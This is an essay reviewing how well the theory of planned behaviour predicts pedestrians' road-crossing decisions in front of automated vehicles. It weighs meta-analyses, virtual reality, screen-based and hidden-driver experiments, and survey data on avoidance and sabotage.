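In the studies that Armitage and Conner pooled, intention and perceived control together explained 27% of the variance in behaviour. The figure was 31% when people reported their own behaviour and 21% when researchers observed it or measured it objectively. A later meta-analysis by McEachan and colleagues (2011) covered 237 tests in which researchers measured intentions first and health behaviour afterwards. The theory explained 19.3% of the variance in behaviour in these tests, and physical activity was easier to predict than most behaviours (23.9%).

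The 21% figure means that researchers using intention and perceived control to guess who will cross more often than the average pedestrian would be correct about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Attitude, norm and control are a step further from behaviour than intention is. In Kaye and colleagues' survey, they explained 46% of the variance in intention. If they affect crossing only through intention, and intention explains about a fifth of the variance in crossing, they account for roughly a tenth of the variance in crossing (.46 × .21). These averages may not hold for crossing in front of driverless cars, but the surveys' vague questions are a reason to expect weaker prediction. Hafeez and colleagues explained 25% of the variance in self-reported behaviour, which is usually easier to predict than observed behaviour.

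### The call to retire the theory

In 2014 the health psychologists Falko Sniehotta, Justin Presseau and Vera Araújo-Soares called on researchers to retire the theory, partly because it predicts behaviour weakly. They also objected to its assumption that everything else about people and their surroundings affects behaviour only through the theory's constructs, but age, social position and features of the environment still predict how much people exercise after researchers account for those constructs.

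They also complained that most tests merely correlate questionnaire answers, and that the few experiments have gone badly. In one, from 2009, Sniehotta gave randomly chosen groups of students different messages about using their university's sports facilities:

- Messages about the outcomes of exercising there improved attitudes, but changed neither intentions nor attendance.
- Messages about other people's approval strengthened the norm and intentions, but not attendance.
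- Messages about what makes it easy or hard changed neither perceived control nor intentions, yet they did affect attendance.

The last result is particularly awkward, because behaviour changed while the constructs that are supposed to explain it did not.

In *The theory of planned behaviour is alive and well*, Ajzen (2014) rejected the call. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Ajzen blames flawed applications of the theory for many of the failed interventions. This is fair for some experiments, because if a message leaves perceived control unchanged, the experiment hasn't tested what happens when perceived control rises. But the theory becomes hard to refute if its defenders can attribute any failed intervention to flawed application.

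Hagger (2015) describes a similar habit in *Retired or Not, the Theory of Planned Behaviour Will Always Be With Us*. Researchers who find no link between the norm and intention tend to report general support for the theory anyway. Something like this happened in the pedestrian research, where Motamedi and colleagues replaced the norm after a null result and didn't question the theory.

Researchers also disagree about extended models. Conner (2014), in *Extending not retiring the theory of planned behaviour*, wants researchers to keep adding to the theory, whereas Sniehotta and colleagues think that such additions credit an old theory with the success of new ideas. Motamedi and colleagues' data give the critics some support, since the four added constructs predict intention almost as well without Ajzen's original constructs as with them. Hagger is in between and sees the theory as a starting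 point for newer models. That seems about right for pedestrians, because perceived control is a useful idea whether or not the whole theory is true.

### Is a crossing planned?

A pedestrian at the kerb decides and acts within seconds, so the word "planned" fits crossing poorly. By contrast, people who intend to exercise next month have weeks to forget or change their minds.

The intention people report in a survey can differ from the one they form when a car comes into view. The intention at the kerb must predict crossing very well, since people seldom step into a road without meaning to. The survey intention may predict it badly, because the respondent didn't know how far away the car would be. Someone who reports a strong intention to cross in front of driverless cars will still wait if one is close and moving fast, and someone who reports hardly any will probably cross if the car is far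 enough away. The theory could therefore explain the decision at the kerb well even if survey answers predicted it poorly.

Habit may describe these decisions better, since people cross the same few roads every day without much thought. The prototype/willingness model may also describe them better, because it distinguishes intending to take a risk from being willing to take it if the chance comes up. Hardly anyone plans to walk in front of a robotaxi, but many people would if one slowed down for them. Ajzen discusses both ideas in his 2011 editorial, *The theory of planned behaviour*. Conner and Norman (2022) consider the strength of intentions in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*. An intention about a vehicle the person has never encountered is unlikely to be strong.

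### "Would you cross?"

An experiment can at least show people the vehicle before asking what they would do. For *Studying pedestrians' crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality*, Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues (2019) filmed a street eight metres wide on the campus of Delft University of Technology. Their 55 participants, mostly students, watched 32 short scenes through a headset. In each scene, they seemed to walk up to the road as either an old Volvo or an automated shuttle approached at 10 or 20 km/h. The film stopped two or four seconds before the vehicle would have arrived, and they had to say immediately whether they would cross.

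In 55% of cases, participants said they would cross. A zebra crossing multiplied the odds of this answer by 2.4, and the longer gap multiplied them by 3.3. The type of vehicle made no difference. A green sign on the shuttle doubled the odds, and a red one cut them by about a third. People with more trust in automated vehicles were somewhat more likely to say they would cross, but this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

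Participants were less willing to cross when the vehicle was slower, but for a given gap in seconds, a slower vehicle is also closer. A vehicle two seconds away is 11.1 metres away at 20 km/h but only 5.6 metres away at 10 km/h. When Nuñez Velasco and colleagues measured the gap in metres, speed no longer had a significant effect.

In two of the study's conditions, the vehicle was 11.1 metres away. In one it was travelling at 20 km/h and would arrive in two seconds, and in the other it was travelling at 10 km/h and would arrive in four. Participants had twice as long to cross in front of the slower vehicle, but their odds of saying yes were only about 30% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. They seem to have judged mostly by distance, although their safety depended on time.

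Perceived control was the best predictor. After each of the first 11 scenes, participants rated how easy it would be to cross and whether they were able to. The combined rating correlated at .74 with their answers, and each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a yes by almost nine. With perceived control in the model, the zebra crossing, the speed and the signs no longer had significant effects. Ajzen's theory predicts this if a zebra crossing or a longer gap works by making it seem easier to cross.

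But participants rated their control after saying whether they would cross, so their answers may have shaped the ratings, as in the truck experiment. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues chose this order so that people would answer quickly. The analysis also used only about a third of the scenes, which made the other effects harder to detect.

### Late for a train

In another Delft experiment, reported in *Pedestrians' road crossing behaviour in front of automated vehicles*, Razmi Rad, Homem de Almeida Correia and Hagenzieker (2020) asked 60 people to steer a figure across a single lane on a computer screen in time to catch a train. The cars travelled at 40 km/h and were three, five or seven seconds away. Black cars were automated and the others had human drivers, although no driver was visible in any of them.

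Each participant crossed 15 times in the first part of the experiment. The table gives the percentage of crossings that began before the first vehicle stopped:

| Condition | Crossed before it stopped |
|---|---|
| Vehicle three seconds away | 33.3% |
| Vehicle five seconds away | 76.3% |
| Vehicle seven seconds away | 91.7% |
| No zebra crossing | 59.3% |
| Zebra crossing | 78.9% |
| Human-driven vehicle | 62.8% |
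| Automated vehicle | 70.0% |
| Participant had heard of driverless vehicles once or twice | 55.8% |
| Participant followed their development | 73.3% |

Participants may have preferred the automated cars because of what they learned during the experiment. The automated cars yielded in six of their nine scenarios and the human-driven ones in three of six, so anyone who noticed the colours had good reason to cross in front of the black, automated cars.

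In the second part, all the cars were automated and showed a green light if they were going to yield and a red one if they weren't. Participants could still force a car with a red light to stop by stepping out, if it had room to brake. They did this most often when the car was five seconds away, and more often at a zebra crossing. Razmi Rad and colleagues see this as support for Adam Millard-Ball's prediction that pedestrians will exploit the caution of driverless cars. Some participants stepped out too late. There were 17 collisions in 720 trials, 14 of them at a zebra crossing with the car three seconds away. If all 14 involved a red light, almost a quarter of the red-light trials under those conditions ended in a collision.

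Seven participants wrongly concluded that a car with a red light would stop at zebra crossings, because they had walked out in front of such cars and seen them brake. Their behaviour had influenced their beliefs, which is the reverse of the order in Ajzen's diagram.

The abstract lists age among the things that affected crossing decisions. In the second part, people under 40 crossed before the vehicle stopped about twice as readily as older people. However, age was significant only in the model that treated each person's 12 crossings as if 12 different people had made them, and not in the model that allowed for lasting differences between participants. Treating the crossings as independent makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, especially as only 14 participants were over 40.

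Trust didn't significantly predict crossing either, once the model allowed for differences between participants. This result is more interesting because it comes close to a test of stated intentions. Before the experiment, participants rated how comfortable they would feel crossing in front of an automated vehicle, which was the main statement in the trust score. They then crossed, though only on a screen. Sixty people are too few to rule out a moderate link. If the true correlation were .30, a study of this size would miss it about a third of the time.

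### The situation and the person

In the train experiment, crossing rose by 58 percentage points when the car was seven seconds away instead of three. The gap between the least informed participants and those who followed the technology was about 17 points. The situation therefore appeared to matter far more than the person in this experiment, but not in the virtual reality experiment.

Nuñez Velasco and colleagues' model estimates how much participants differed in their general willingness to cross, whatever the scene. These lasting differences have a variance of 0.92 on the model's scale. The variance due to the gap, the speed and the zebra crossing follows from their coefficients (squared, and divided by four because each feature took one of two values half the time):

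(1.21² + 0.94² + 0.89²) / 4 = 0.79

The model also includes a fixed variance of 3.29 for everything else. The three features of the scene therefore account for about 16% of the total variance and lasting differences between people for about 18%, leaving two thirds that neither explains.

Much of the contrast between the experiments comes from the gaps that the researchers chose. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues tested two and four seconds to get gaps that some people would accept and others refuse. Three and seven seconds are much further apart. If an experiment compared one second with 20, almost everybody would make the same choices and personality would hardly matter. The surveys, by contrast, barely describe the situation, so nearly all the differences they can measure are between people.

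The 18% also limits how well a questionnaire can predict single choices. Even one that measured each person's general willingness perfectly would explain less than a fifth of the variation. It would predict much better how often someone said yes over all 32 scenes, because the chance variation would largely average out. Surveys may therefore be somewhat useful for predicting a person's habits, even if they are nearly useless for predicting the next crossing.

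Some people are consistently more willing to cross than others, and trust explains little of that difference. When Nuñez Velasco and colleagues accounted for trust, the signs and whether participants had recognised the shuttle as automated, the variance between people fell only from 0.92 to 0.88.

The situation has a further advantage for car designers, who control part of it. In virtual experiments for the University of Leeds thesis *Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, Yang (2024) found that braking and sideways movement influenced crossing decisions more than a zebra crossing did. Participants also changed their decisions as they repeatedly encountered the same signals, so a survey taken beforehand would have become outdated.

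### From the headset to the street

Participants in virtual reality can't get hurt, and the worst outcome of the train experiment was a red screen. Some evidence suggests they behave much as usual anyway. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues cite a comparison by Bhagavathula and colleagues in which pedestrians made similar decisions in a real and a virtual setting. Jayaraman and colleagues (2020) compared people crossing in front of virtual automated vehicles with published observations of people crossing in front of real, human-driven ones, and found similar behaviour. Because both the vehicle and the setting differed, that comparison can't isolate the effect of automation.

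In an experiment by Farooq and colleagues, most participants preferred to cross in front of an automated vehicle when they saw the scene in immersive virtual reality, but not when they read about it or watched an animated video. This suggests that people may answer a written survey differently than they would if they could see the road. It doesn't show that people prefer automated vehicles, because the automated and conventional vehicles appeared at different kinds of junction.

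A field experiment by Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues found a more direct mismatch. Its 24 participants encountered a real car that sometimes carried a "self-driving" sign or had an inattentive driver. They said the driver's state and the car's appearance affected their intention to cross, but the gaps they accepted did not differ significantly between conditions.

### A driver in a seat costume

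Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016, *Ghost Driver*) wanted to observe people who didn't know they were in an experiment, so they dressed a driver as a car seat and fixed sensors and "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers to a Volkswagen. In the first trials of the method, more than 80% of participants believed the car was driving itself (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2015, *Ghost driver*).

The 2016 study had 67 participants at two places on the Stanford campus, a traffic circle full of cyclists and the exit of a car park. Pedestrians at the exit had the right of way. On the first day, the driver approached them cautiously. On the second day, the driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly moved the car again just as the pedestrian was about to cross.

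Pedestrians reported seeing no driver but mostly crossed without difficulty. Some were looking at their phones and never looked at the car. Pedestrians hesitated when the car moved into their path, as they probably would have with any car. The result is good evidence that people can manage without a driver's signals where cars have to stop for them. But Rothenbücher and colleagues mainly wanted to show that their method worked, and they did not send the same car past with its driver visible, so the study doesn't show that a missing driver changes nothing.

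*On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors...* (2020), a later study that used a hidden driver with 130 people in the Netherlands, suggests that pedestrians do change their behaviour when a car appears to have no driver. Part of the change may be curiosity, since people appear to look longer at a car with an empty front seat. In a two-day Swiss field trial, described in Swisstech's *How people on foot react to automated vehicles*, many people looked for someone in charge of the vehicle. Older pedestrians were more afraid of it, while younger ones trusted it more or were barely impressed.

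Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, used the method on British roads and filmed 520 pedestrians. The car had a display showing a human face, a car motif or an abstract pattern, or no display at all. Pedestrians looked at the face more often and for longer, and it was the most popular display. Yet many of the 64 survey respondents said they still relied on the car's movement to decide when to cross, even though they wanted future driverless cars to communicate with them. People's preferences for a display are therefore a poor guide to whether they need one.

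### Avoiding the cars or getting in their way

Studies of crossing leave out anyone who takes another route. Harkin, Harkin and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptance towards automated vehicles in urban traffic*, asked 1,995 Munich residents whether they would cross in front of automated vehicles, avoid them or sabotage them. They also asked how residents expected the vehicles to behave towards them and affect city traffic.

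People's expectations of direct encounters with the vehicles were the most important predictor. Together with wider expectations and personal characteristics, they accurately predicted general attitudes and the intentions to cross and to avoid, but did not predict the intention to sabotage well, perhaps because few people will admit to it, which leaves little variation to explain. People may also sabotage a car on impulse, or because of a grievance unrelated to how it behaves around pedestrians.

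Avoidance matters for interpreting the other studies. If nervous people avoid streets with driverless cars, the pedestrians who remain will look confident, and researchers who film them will overestimate how comfortable the public is. There are small signs of avoidance at the kerb. Large and colleagues note that some pedestrians in Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues' experiment changed their path and crossed behind the vehicle.

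They also cite hidden-driver studies in which people played with the car to test its sensors or behaved aggressively towards it. Robotaxis in service have been attacked more severely. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo cars on fire. Such an incident has little to do with crossing the road, and it doesn't show how often attacks happen or what the many people who walk past a robotaxi without incident think of it.

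### Beliefs and crossings from the same people

To test the theory in front of driverless vehicles, researchers would have to measure attitude, norm, control and intention and then observe the same people crossing. No published study appears to have done this. The closest ones each have part of it:

| Study | Beliefs measured | When | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuñez Velasco and colleagues | Perceived control, trust | After answering | Said yes or no |
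| Razmi Rad and colleagues | Trust, usual behaviour as a pedestrian | Before crossing | Moved a figure on a screen |
| Rothenbücher and colleagues | Impressions of the car | After crossing | Crossed in front of a real car with a hidden driver |
| Large and colleagues | Clarity of the display, confidence, trust | After the encounter | Crossed in front of a real car with a hidden driver |

The Pony AI experiment did observe people in front of a real robotaxi, but they answered the receptivity questionnaire afterwards.

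A study comparing people's intentions with their actual crossing would not be especially difficult. Researchers could describe a particular crossing, ask people whether they intend to cross there, and bring them to it a week later with the car approaching at several distances. Each person would need many trials, because a single trial is a poor measure of their behavior, and some of the cars should have human drivers. About 85 participants, fewer than in any of the main surveys, would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .30 between intention and how often people crossed.
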